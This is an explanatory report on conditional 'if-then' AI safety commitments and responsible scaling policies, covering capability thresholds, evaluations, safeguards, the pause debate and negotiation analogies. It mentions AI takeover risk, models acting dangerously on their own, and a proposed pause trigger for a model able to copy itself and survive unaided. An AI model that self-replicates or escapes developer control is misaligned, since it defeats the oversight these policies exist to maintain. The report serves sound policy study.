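# Why conditional AI safety commitments appeal to both optimists and pessimists

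## What a conditional safety commitment is, and who disagrees about AI risk

A conditional AI safety commitment is a promise or rule that if a model has capability X, its developer must put safeguards Y in place before continuing work. An AI company can make the promise voluntarily, or a government can write it into law. These commitments are commonly called "if-then commitments", the name Holden Karnofsky gave them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. They are central to most frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers publish the capabilities they consider dangerous and the precautions they will take. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP.

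The people who proposed conditional commitments hoped they would also solve a political problem. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could sign the same rule now and use later evidence to settle who was right. Whether they can depends partly on how the rule works and partly on what they disagree about.

### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky's example is a model that can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Someone with enough training in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon already, according to *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Few people have that training, but a model that could coach a beginner through each laboratory step would make the expertise available to anyone with an account.

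The commitment starts with a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. In his version, a model reaches the threshold when its advice would give a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Only this ability counts, regardless of the model's size, price or the computing power used to train it, so a small model can reach the threshold while a huge one does not.

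A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a given model has got that far. Ideally, testers would recruit determined people with no relevant expertise, give them basic equipment, textbooks, a search engine and the model, and ask them to make the weapon. A control group would get everything except the model. The gap between the two groups' results is the model's uplift. Nobody can run this experiment, since success would mean releasing a weapon, so testers approximate it. They can set laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but use a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat line, see where the advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into automated tests. The cheapest method, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

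The simple tests are mainly useful for ruling out danger. They are easier than building a weapon, so a model that does badly on them probably can't coach anyone through building one, but doing well is much weaker evidence that it can. A model that does well is in the grey zone, where its developer can no longer argue that the risk is low and nobody can yet show convincingly that it is high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Tests can also mislead. Testers who prompt a model badly will miss abilities that it has, and a model that has memorised similar problems will look more able than it is.

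In the weapon example, the commitment calls for two safeguards if the model reaches the threshold. The developer may release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. Either safeguard achieves little without the other, because anyone who has the weights can remove the training that makes the model refuse.

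Until a developer can provide the safeguards, it should not release the model or, in Karnofsky's version, even store it. In METR's version, a developer that can't prevent misuse must hold the model back even from its own staff, and one that can't protect the weights must secure them as well as it can and stop building further models with such capabilities until its security improves.

The remaining part is a safety margin before the threshold. Because the tests are approximate, a commitment can take effect when results suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present. Google DeepMind's framework does this through early-warning evaluations with their own alert levels. However, a wider margin means that developers will more often apply heavy safeguards to models that turn out to be harmless. METR conceded in 2023 that nobody could promise tests that catch the real warnings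 without constant false alarms.

METR's list of components also includes accountability, a way for outsiders to check that the company did what it said. Without it, the company that stands to lose from a delay is the only judge of whether the threshold has been reached.

### Where the form came from

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. Critics replied that less careful developers would use the time to catch up, that progress would jump once the pause ended, and that safety researchers would lose the chance to study stronger models. Some of these critics shared the concerns in the letter but preferred to continue development while agreeing beforehand on which findings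 would require a stop. Supporters of an immediate pause answered that laws take years and treaties longer, so a government that waits for warning signs before it starts negotiating will act too late. Even defenders of conditional commitments admitted that a flat ban is easier to explain and harder to game.

In a September 2023 post, METR, then called ARC Evals, described a conditional policy in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. Anthropic published the first such policy the same month, promising to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. It dropped that promise in February 2026, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026). Karnofsky, who had helped with the early thinking and would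 later lead the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, presented this kind of policy in 2024 as something regulators could use as well as companies.

The argument over pausing continued after the new proposal, even among its authors. In October 2023 METR amended its post because readers feared it was offering conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, effective worldwide pause. In the amended text, METR notes that its members had varying views on the question.

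### How many developers have a framework

The latest full count of companies with frontier AI safety policies, in the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), lists twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Williams and Freund give the same total in March 2026, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) still relies on METR's figures.

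All twelve belong to a group of twenty companies that have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to publish such a framework. Sixteen signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four joined later. Of the other eight, IBM and Samsung had published narrower documents and six had published nothing of the kind when METR compiled its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to early June, found no published framework at some of the best-known developers outside the United States: Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek in China, and Mistral in France.

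Only some of the twelve frameworks amount to conditional commitments. METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight, but not always from the same companies. Only six developers appear on all three of METR's lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Anthropic has since dropped its pause promise, and the Future of Life Institute judges that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided theirs.

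Developers can still rewrite most of these promises on their own. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023. Law has begun to make part of the arrangement binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, describe in it how they define and assess their thresholds, and comply with it.

### Optimists

In this report, an optimist is someone who thinks that catastrophic harm from AI is unlikely, distant or manageable. A person can hold one of these beliefs while rejecting the others.

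A timing sceptic thinks that dangerous capabilities are far off but would accept safeguards if they appeared. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the first point in May 2024, when he wrote on X that before anyone urgently works out how to control machines much smarter than people, someone needs the beginnings of a design for one smarter than a house cat. Like most people, he doesn't fit neatly into one category, since he has also argued that intelligent machines would have no drive to dominate anybody.

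A harm sceptic can accept that AI models will become very capable and still doubt that they will cause a catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society gradually, and that institutions and ordinary defences can adapt as it does.

Accelerationists see slowing AI as the larger harm. As president, Donald Trump comes close to this position. He called off the first signing of an executive order on AI, saying he did not want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (September 2026). The article also describes a prevailing belief in his administration that the United States must outpace China. He signed an order in June 2026, but it only asks companies to voluntarily give the government access to their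 most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

Suppose a convincing test shows tomorrow that a model can coach a novice through making a working weapon. The timing sceptic, who has been waiting for this evidence, should now accept the safeguards. The harm sceptic may reply that the novice still needs materials, a laboratory and a lot of luck, and that the police and public-health services also offer protection. An accelerationist could fully accept the result and still oppose the delay, arguing that a rival country will not wait.

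### Pessimists

Pessimists think catastrophic harm is likely enough and near enough to justify costly precautions now. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". CBS News reports that Evan Hubinger, who still works there, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans. These statements leave open whether anyone would see the danger coming, which matters at least as much for a conditional commitment as the danger's size or timing.

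Some pessimists expect visible warning signs. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the intellectual content of its 2023 proposal, argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that AI would probably transform the world gradually enough for weaker systems to have large effects before the most powerful ones arrived. If so, the weaker systems would give people something to measure while there was still time to respond.

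Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event short of the arrival of human-level AI would produce general agreement that it was close. Someone who accepts this has little use for a commitment that takes effect only after a certain test result, however strict its safeguards. Two people who assign the same probability to catastrophe could therefore disagree about whether to sign one.

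### Whom the proposal had in mind

The original descriptions of the compromise cover only some of these people. The optimist METR describes thinks it is "too early to worry" about capabilities with catastrophic potential, and wants to keep building more advanced systems to understand the threats. The optimist Karnofsky describes thinks the capability will not emerge for a very long time, if ever. Both are timing sceptics, who disagree with pessimists about when, or whether, a capability will arrive. Neither description covers people who expect the capability but doubt it will cause a catastrophe, or people who worry more about delay than about the model itself.

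METR described the pessimists more broadly, as people who think AI could be extremely dangerous and who "seek things like moratoriums". This description covers both Christiano, who expects gradual change, and Yudkowsky, who argues that there will be no fire alarm to warn us. METR touches on the difference between them only in a parenthesis, where it says that its policies should halt development when dangerous capabilities appear, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!"

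## Why the same rule looks cheap to an optimist and protective to a pessimist

METR argued for responsible scaling policies under the heading "RSPs are desirable under both high and low estimates of risk", and its argument depends on the test results people expect. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities soon expects the policy to halt development, while someone who thinks the fear is premature expects it to change very little. They don't have to settle the question before signing, because each expects the tests to confirm their view.

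METR describes the appeal to optimists in two slightly different ways. In its summary, development continues where worries about dangerous capabilities "have not yet emerged", while in the fuller section it continues where those worries "were overblown". A test can only support the first wording, because if a model fails to coach a novice this year, its successor may still succeed next year. A pessimist can therefore accept a clean result without conceding anything about the future, though it won't satisfy an optimist who wanted a final verdict.

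The optimist's and the pessimist's reasons for accepting the rule both depend on METR's proviso that evaluations are accurate. If a test misses a dangerous ability, the rule doesn't protect the pessimist, while a false alarm makes the optimist take unnecessary precautions.

### Karnofsky's compromise

In *We're Not Ready* (October 2023), Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained why he supported these policies although he wanted something stronger. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend), or something similar, at 10 to 90 percent if people build advanced AI soon and in roughly the current way. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a worldwide pause on making AI more generally capable, on building more of the chips that matter most for training it, and on research that makes training more efficient.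 He thought this pause, or a series of pauses with small steps between them, should perhaps last decades. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

He didn't expect to get that pause, and he worried that a campaign for it might produce a flawed one instead. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others, or a ban might cover large training runs but not chips or algorithms, so that progress would be unusually fast once the ban ended. He thought a US law against training runs larger than the current ones, with broad public support, would probably be good even before any international enforcement, but a pause that rested on executive orders, which the next administration would probably overturn, seemed bad to him. He held both opinions with low confidence.

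Karnofsky saw conditional policies as a "robustly good compromise" with people who disagreed with him, and he had more kinds of people in mind than METR did. Some think the risks are far off or ridiculous. Others think the risks are real and close but expect security and safety research to keep up, partly because researchers learn more from better models. Still others accept that the risks are real and close, but consider them fairly small and care more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. Karnofsky thought all of them should support conditional policies, and that such a broad consensus would make good regulation easier to get.

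He did not argue the point separately for each group, and it holds better for some than for others. People who expect the danger to be distant can sign because they think the rule will rarely take effect. People who expect the safeguards to be ready on time can sign because they think nobody will have to wait. But someone who expects the capability soon and worries mainly about losing a race has good reason to expect the rule to take effect, and they object to the delay.

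Karnofsky offered his fellow pessimists a first step. A person can agree that certain findings would justify a pause without ruling out other reasons for one, so the list of conditions could grow later. He thought the most valuable part was agreement that the world should prepare for a pause at all. An optimist reading the same passage may conclude that accepting these conditions will lead to requests for more.

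In his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he makes a narrower claim, about people who disagree on timing. Those who think the capability could appear imminently might expect the commitment to produce "important risk mitigations soon". Those who doubt that timing might expect the commitment to "amount to little beyond running evaluations". Both groups are reading the same text, but they disagree about how often anyone will have to act on it.

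Defenders of the conditional version in the 2023 pause debate also argued that almost anyone can accept that people shouldn't build a very dangerous AI system, so most of the resistance concerns where the danger begins. A ban on everything stronger than GPT-4 puts that point in the present, so companies would have to give up work already under way. Under a rule that applies only after a model has shown a particular ability, nobody has to give up anything yet. One version would have required a developer to pause once its model could complete, with 80 percent reliability, 80 percent of the subtasks involved in copying itself and surviving unaided. These defenders expected the will to pause to grow with the evidence, so a pause that began later might last longer.

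### The same device in business and climate policy

Negotiators call this arrangement a contingent contract. The parties agree beforehand on what will follow from each outcome of an uncertain event. *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen*, an article from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes a builder who promises to finish an extension in two months and a homeowner who doesn't believe it. The homeowner can offer a 5 percent bonus for finishing on time and demand a 5 percent penalty for finishing late. A builder who meant the promise should be happy to accept. Lawrence Susskind, the MIT professor whose account the article follows, says the parties can then "live with" their differences. This is close to what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement.

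Disagreement can even make a deal possible. In an article adapted from their 2006 book *3-D Negotiation*, Lax and Sebenius describe an entrepreneur who is selling a fast-growing electronics company to a buyer who expects much less of it. No single price suits both. The buyer can instead pay a fixed sum now and a further sum later that depends on the company's performance, which is called an earn-out. The seller values the later payment highly because she expects to receive it, and the buyer thinks it will cost little because he doesn't expect to owe it.

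A course exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates the effect with numbers. Jessie is negotiating pay with a team called the Sharks and thinks they have a 60 percent chance of winning the title, while the team thinks the chance is 10 percent. By their own estimates, each dollar of bonus for winning is therefore worth 60 cents to Jessie and costs the team 10 cents, whereas a dollar of ordinary salary is worth a dollar to Jessie and costs the team a dollar.

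Ross McKitrick, a Canadian economist, proposed something similar for climate change, another polarised risk. *Calling the Carbon Bluff* (McKitrick, 2007) argued for tying a carbon tax to the warming that actually occurs, so that sceptics and alarmists alike "should expect their wishes to be answered". The tax would follow the average temperature of the lower atmosphere over the tropics. McKitrick's *Let policy follow science* proposed starting it at about $5 per ton of carbon, with no increase if emissions caused no warming. If they caused the warming that the UN's climate panel projected, the tax would rise by $4 to $24 per ton each decade.

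McKitrick and Lee later modeled this formally in *Forming a Majority Coalition for Carbon Taxes under a State-Contingent Updating Rule*. In their model, wider disagreement about future warming undermined support for a tax fixed in advance, while a tax that responded to temperature won a majority. The voters were hypothetical, so the result shows that the idea is coherent but not whether real voters would support it.

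One objection to the climate version also applies to AI. A post on MasterResource, an energy-policy blog, pointed out that a tax meant to satisfy sceptics has to start low, in case they are right, and would then have to increase sharply if temperatures rose. A conditional AI commitment requires a much bigger change, from testing alone to a full set of safeguards, and a developer that has not prepared for it will be late in putting those safeguards in place.

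A conditional commitment is harder to trust when the party that judges whether the condition has been met has a stake in the answer. Lax and Sebenius write that an earn-out needs adequate incentives and monitoring. Guhan Subramanian, a Harvard professor cited in the Program on Negotiation article, warns that the other side may know something you don't. For example, a homeowner can end up paying a builder a bonus for meeting a deadline the builder was never in danger of missing. An AI developer usually knows more about its model than anyone outside does, and it also pays for the safeguards if the model reaches the threshold. According to Williams and Freund, one reason Anthropic gave for rewriting its policy in 2026 was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached the higher thresholds, because they would have brought very costly safeguards or even a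 pause. In an earn-out, the seller would watch for this, but a company that makes a promise in its own published policy has no such counterparty.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model with the dangerous capability would cause 100 units of harm without safeguards. Safeguards cost 10 units and remove 80 percent of the harm, leaving 20 units. The optimist puts the chance that the capability exists at 5 percent, and the pessimist puts it at 70 percent. They agree on everything else, and both count losses to society as a whole.

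With no rule, the expected loss is the probability that the capability exists times 100. With safeguards always on, it is 10 plus that probability times 20. A conditional rule with perfect timing puts safeguards in place exactly when the capability exists. The loss is 30 if the capability exists (10 for the safeguards and 20 for the remaining harm) and zero if it doesn't.

| Expected loss | Optimist (5%) | Pessimist (70%) |
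|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 | 70 |
| Safeguards always on | 11 | 24 |
| Conditional rule, perfectly timed | 1.5 | 21 |

The optimist and the pessimist both do best under the conditional rule, but they disagree about permanent safeguards. For the optimist, permanent safeguards cost 10 and prevent an expected harm of only 4, so having no rule is better. For the pessimist, they prevent an expected harm of 56 at the same cost. The expected harm prevented equals the cost at a probability of 12.5 percent, and people on either side of that figure will disagree about permanent safeguards for as long as they disagree about the odds.

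Optimists and pessimists can choose the same rule because the probability that the capability exists no longer affects which choice is best. If the capability exists, the conditional rule prevents 80 of harm at a cost of 10, leaving everyone 70 better off than with no rule. If it doesn't exist, the two are equal. A lower probability makes the expected saving smaller but can't turn it into a loss. If p is the probability, H the harm, r the share of the harm that safeguards remove and c their cost, the rule's advantage over having no rule is p(rH − c), and its advantage over permanent safeguards is (1 − p)c. As long as safeguards are worth their cost against a dangerous model, neither quantity is negative for any p.

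The rule is therefore a different kind of bargain from Jessie's bonus. *Speculative Contracts* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2005) proposes treating contingent contracts as bets between parties who start from different beliefs. If Jessie and the Sharks agreed about the odds, the bonus would only move money from one to the other, with no joint gain. But two people who both put the capability at 30 percent would still prefer the conditional rule to the alternatives. Neither side loses the way a bettor does, either. If the capability appears, the optimist was wrong about the odds but still shares in the protection.

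The betting comparison fits better if the optimist sees the safeguards as a concession with no benefit. Permanent safeguards would then mean a certain loss of 10 for the optimist, while the conditional rule would mean an expected loss of 0.5. The conditional rule would still give the pessimist most of what they want, since it cuts their expected loss from 70 to 21.

The pessimist's preference for the conditional rule over permanent safeguards is much weaker, 21 against 24. It comes entirely from not having safeguards in the 30 percent of cases where the capability is absent, and it could disappear if the trigger sometimes came late. A pessimist who could get permanent safeguards would therefore lose little by holding out for them. Karnofsky compromised because he thought no big coalition would support the pause he wanted, a consideration the table does not include.

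### False alarms and early spending

No real test has perfect timing. In this example, a false alarm means that the developer applies the safeguards although the model lacks the capability. Suppose this happens in half the cases where the capability is absent. The optimist, who thinks there is a 95 percent chance that it is absent, now expects to lose 1.5 as before plus 4.75 on needless safeguards. That makes 6.25, compared with 5 under no rule. The rule leaves the optimist better off only if the false-alarm rate is below about 37 percent.

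False alarms matter little to the pessimist. Even if every harmless model set off the alarm, making the safeguards permanent, the pessimist's expected loss would be 24, far below the 70 expected without a rule. Optimists tolerate far fewer false alarms. Someone who gives the capability a 2 percent chance prefers no rule once the false alarm rate exceeds about 14 percent, and at a 1 percent chance the limit is about 7 percent. Pessimists have good reason to want a generous safety margin, but the extra false alarms it causes are most likely to lose the support of people who think the capability least likely.

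Nobody knows the real rate of false alarms. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, which puts them in the grey zone. An optimist may well count some of Anthropic's precautionary safeguards as false alarms, but calculating the rate would require knowing which models really lacked the capability.

Safeguards also take time to build. Karnofsky thought that adequate information security could take years, so a developer that waits for the trigger won't have it when it is needed. The Carnegie Endowment primer treats early preparation as one of the benefits of a commitment. A company can plan its hiring around the date when it expects the capability, and Anthropic had already said that its security and safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready for its next level of safeguards. A pessimist sees this preparation as protection that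 starts before any threshold is reached, while an optimist sees it as money spent preparing for something that will probably never happen.

In the example, early spending has the same effect as false alarms. If there are no false alarms, the optimist will accept paying up to about 37 percent of the safeguards' price in advance. So the optimist of 2024, who expected little beyond evaluations, was right only if preparation was cheap or the company delayed it. Delaying it would take away much of what the pessimist was promised.

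### Disagreement about cost and harm

When the capability exists, the rule prevents 80 in harm and the safeguards cost 10, so the rule saves 70. If either the harm prevented or the cost of the safeguards changes enough, the rule is not worth adopting, whatever the probability.

The same commitment can be a heavier burden for developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Users can then strip out the protections, so a commitment may mean that these developers can't publish at all. Karnofsky accepted that some catastrophic risks might justify better security at a company that keeps its weights private, but not the loss of an open model's benefits.

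The cost also depends on the threshold. Anthropic found its third-level safeguards, against help with chemical and biological weapons, affordable. It doubted that it could manage the higher levels alone, and quoted a finding by RAND, a research organisation, that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". METR had already written in 2023 that a model with the potential to cause human extinction might require an indefinite pause. An optimist who signed because the safeguards cost 10 has not thereby agreed to a pause that costs 90. In the example, that would be too much even if the capability were certain to exist.

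For an accelerationist, most of the rule's burden is delay. If a rival pulls ahead during the wait, that loss adds to the burden of the safeguards, and once the total passes 80 the accelerationist rejects the rule at every probability. The early proposals dealt with rivals through escape clauses. METR's version let a developer continue in some scenarios if it thought other developers' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted every other way to prevent that risk, including lobbying hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Under Karnofsky's looser sample wording from 2024, a company might stop adhering if a competitor outside the commitment was close to building a more capable model. Such a clause makes the promise easier to accept for anyone worried about losing a race, but the pessimist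 may lose the protection during a close race, when developers have the strongest reasons to neglect safety.

The two people in the example count losses to everyone, but a company has a further reason to weigh things differently. It pays for the safeguards itself, while most of the harm from a weapon would fall on other people. If safeguards cost 10 and prevent 80 of harm, a company that counts just its own losses would come out ahead only if it expected to bear more than an eighth of that harm. Karnofsky warns in his primer against expecting voluntary commitments to keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, so he wanted regulation to follow.

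Some people doubt that a dangerous model would do much harm. Safeguards that cost 10 and remove 80 percent of the harm are worth their cost only if the harm is above 12.5. Anyone who expects less harm than that will reject the rule, no matter how likely they think a dangerous model is. If the harm is 10, for instance, a dangerous model costs society 10 without the rule and 12 with it, because the safeguards cost 10 and leave 2 of the harm.

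Karnofsky sets this disagreement aside with an assumption. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, he wrote that whether any commitment is wise depends on the specifics of the risk, and he provisionally assumed that the benefits of some version of his weapons example outweighed its drawbacks. He left open how much damage would count as catastrophic, though he offered the Covid-19 pandemic, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point. In an appendix, he also granted that the danger depends on how well prepared society is. Strict enough controls on key materials and technologies, such as made-to-order DNA, could make these weapons infeasible to produce even with expert advice.

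A harm sceptic already believes something close to this, and the tests in a conditional commitment measure only what a model can do. To change the sceptic's mind, testers would need evidence about the materials, the controls and the damage.

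## Agreement on a rule without agreement on reasons

Judges on the same court often disagree about what a constitution is for, but they still have to decide cases together. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, a *Harvard Law Review* article, Sunstein (1995) explained that they do this by agreeing on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, with no more theory than the case requires. When an abstract principle divides them, they look for a more specific point they can agree on.

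Sunstein thought people outside the courts do the same. In one of his examples, people can support the same law protecting endangered species for different reasons. Some believe they have duties to nature itself, some worry about the stability of ecosystems, and some hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. His Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, begin with a passage in which John Stuart Mill wrote that people who differ over the ultimate standard of right and wrong often agree on "secondary ends".

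### Why leaving reasons out can help

A divided society can't wait for its members to agree on first principles, and most people lack the time to work them out. Losing is also easier to bear when a ruling is narrow than when it rests on a grand theory, because the losers aren't told that their deepest beliefs are wrong. Sunstein saw leaving first principles aside as a form of mutual respect and a source of social stability.

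He also saw limits to such agreements. People can agree on an unjust practice, and they are unlikely to notice the injustice if nobody examines the reasons for the practice. The narrow explanation may also not cover a new case, and then the participants have to argue about the principles they had put off.

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes two kinds of agreement. People can agree on an abstract formulation, such as freedom of speech, without agreeing on what it protects, which lets them write a constitution together. They can also agree on a particular doctrine or practice without agreeing on why it is right, which lets them live under that constitution.

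### Which kind a conditional commitment is

Almost everyone in the AI debate can accept the principle that developers must mitigate severe risks. People sceptical of AI harms accept it because they think few risks are severe, and pessimists accept it because they think many are. The principle commits neither group to anything until someone decides what counts as severe. In this respect it resembles freedom of speech, which people can support while disagreeing about what it protects.

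A rule might name an uplift test, which measures how much a model helps people with laboratory tasks, and set the largest gap allowed between people who use the model and people who don't. If a model exceeds that gap, the developer may not release it until outside testers have tried and failed to get the same help from the public version. Someone can accept this rule without any view on how dangerous AI will be in ten years, so accepting it is much closer to agreeing on a particular practice than to agreeing on a forecast.

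The comparison to a court is imperfect because judges agree on a result after the facts are in, while people who accept a conditional commitment agree on one before the facts exist. They still have to argue about whether the tasks resemble real weapons work and how large a gap is too large, where the commitment leaves these questions open.

One document can contain both agreement on a practice and agreement on a principle. Anthropic's first policy was fairly concrete about its third safety level, which mainly concerned misuse, but offered only a tentative guess about the fourth, where a model might also act dangerously on its own. *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023) is a dialogue on the forum LessWrong between a critic of these policies and a more hopeful participant, who both described the missing part as an IOU. The hopeful participant was not very worried about the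 third level anyway. People who welcomed the policy had therefore agreed on a practice for the less alarming models, but on little more than a principle for the ones pessimists fear most.

How far supporters of a commitment share reasons for it also depends on who they are. A timing sceptic and a pessimist may give the same reason for wanting safeguards on a model that can coach a bioterrorist. Reasons for securing model weights differ more. Someone worried about a race with China can want tight security so that a rival can't steal the model, while a pessimist wants it so that nobody can strip out the model's protections. Both can support the same security measures, but they will disagree when the rule calls for a delay.

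The political philosopher John Rawls hoped for a deeper kind of agreement, which he called an overlapping consensus. People with different religions and moral doctrines would accept the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons, and would keep accepting them even if their side gained the power to impose its views. He contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each party keeps only while it suits them, like the toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Sunstein's agreements require less shared principle than an overlapping consensus, and some are no more stable than a truce. Agreement on a voluntary safety policy is fragile because the developer can rewrite the policy alone.

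### An earlier use of the idea in AI policy

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy two years before METR's proposal. It addressed the divide between researchers focused on near-term problems, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those focused on long-term ones, including the risks from far more capable systems. Both groups already wanted governments to act on AI. A compromise between optimists and pessimists is harder because many optimists want governments to do less.

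Stix and Maas feared that researchers who quarrelled in public would lose influence with policymakers. They cited nanotechnology, where a bitter public debate in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left a caricature of the field. As a model to follow, they pointed to a group of scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists kept a high level of consensus on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. For AI, Stix and Maas suggested that the two groups could work together on norms for publishing research that others might misuse. One group might worry about fraud and disinformation and the other about the open development of very advanced systems, but both could support more careful publication.

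Stix and Maas thought an incompletely theorized agreement makes sense when people urgently need to act and are unlikely to settle their disagreement soon. Conditional commitments are an awkward fit. METR and Karnofsky hoped that test results would settle much of the disagreement. Stix and Maas also acknowledged that anyone who recommends such an agreement has already judged the matter urgent, which others may dispute. A timing sceptic who sees no hurry may prefer to keep arguing.

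Stix and Maas also described ways this kind of agreement can go wrong. It can be brittle, because people who never explored their differences don't know which future question will split them. It can also settle on vague principles, such as a duty to ensure responsible AI development, which look like agreement but give no guidance. Stix and Maas called this the worst of both worlds, since it discourages open argument without producing a policy, and they advised keeping to concrete measures such as certification with named safety tests. Developers and their critics have since fought over how specific the wording of thresholds should be.

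One remaining worry is that two groups may compromise on a policy too early, cutting short a conversation that would have led both to prefer a different one.

### Whether supporters hid what they believed

*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023) made a much harsher complaint along these lines. Connor Leahy, then head of the AI company Conjecture, and Alfour wrote that a saner world would already have stopped all progress toward artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks), and that without a stop there is more than a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. They claimed that many AI safety researchers privately agree but endorse responsible scaling policies far more loudly, and so mislead everyone else about what the field thinks should happen. They answered "YOU ARE the Overton window" to researchers who feel that a stop lies outside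 the range of ideas that the public and politicians will take seriously.

Paul Christiano, one of the people they criticised, replied in the comments that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, so he expected it to require clearer evidence. A campaign against responsible scaling policies had inadvertently supported his claim to openness by using his own public risk estimates. Control AI, a group whose director also worked at Conjecture, had sent a truck around Parliament Square in London with a video of Christiano giving a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover and a 50 percent chance of doom overall.

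Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objected that Leahy and Alfour attributed to people a belief many of them didn't hold. Someone can think the present course very dangerous and still expect policies short of an immediate stop to bring the risk below 10 percent. Greenblatt put the risk at something like 35 percent, though he said his numbers were not well considered. He thought good scaling policies, required by a regulator, could reduce it to under 5 percent, partly by forcing a stop where one appeared necessary.

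Greenblatt also complained that the post treated different kinds of pause as one. Like Karnofsky, he doubted the value of halting only large training runs. A pause that covered chips would be more useful, but it would mean something close to asking Nvidia, which designs the most advanced chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them, to mostly shut down. He thought it unsurprising that people did not simply call for a pause, since even its supporters would have to work out which version beats a well-designed conditional policy.

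Joe Collman agreed with most of what Greenblatt had written but thought the charge had some merit. He thought METR's language loosely suggested, without supporting argument, that a full pause was too extreme to be worth arguing about. In a comment quoted in *AI 35 Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), a roundup of that month's debate, he wrote that everyone with significant influence on policy should know that people in the field consider a stop a good or ideal solution, and that the only reasons against it concern whether it is achievable in the right form. He thought a stop was much less likely if most of those with influence didn't realise that. Greenblatt conceded that METR should have noted that its conclusion wasn't entirely obvious, though he didn't consider this a huge error.

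The accusation of lying is weak. Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano, pointed out that most people wouldn't call it lying to leave a belief unstated, and that the post contained very little evidence about Christiano's motives. Collman's complaint is harder to answer, because an incompletely theorized agreement works by leaving out the reasons. A minister who reads only the agreed rule will learn which results call for which safeguards, but not how many of the rule's supporters would rather stop now.

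In court, a judge who accepts the result but not the reasoning can publish a concurring opinion, which shows readers how far the agreement goes. Karnofsky did something similar in *We're Not Ready*, where he wrote that the world would pause now if it were up to him. Several people had told him it would help to say so explicitly, and he worried that others might mistake his lack of campaigning for opposition. METR published a similar but shorter disclosure that month, noting that its members' views varied. The critics had found a real gap, which Karnofsky and METR narrowed in only a few paragraphs. However, a policymaker who reads a company's own framework will find neither statement there.

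### What the name implies

Part of the dispute was over the phrase "responsible scaling policy". Scaling means training larger and more capable models. The critic in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* thought the phrase implied that a company can scale responsibly, that it should keep scaling by default, and that the speed of scaling is what matters most. The critic quoted James Payor, who suspected that the name was meant to make it harder to coordinate a stop to scaling. Payor thought "AGI Scaling Policy" would be more honest, though he otherwise liked the content. The more hopeful participant agreed that the name is misleading but doubted that it did much harm.

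The critic suggested the name "Conditional Pause Commitments" instead. A company would state when it would stop and when it would resume, and outsiders could then criticise those conditions. The other participant also preferred this name, but objected that it leaves out the safeguards. When a company should stop depends partly on the protections it already has.

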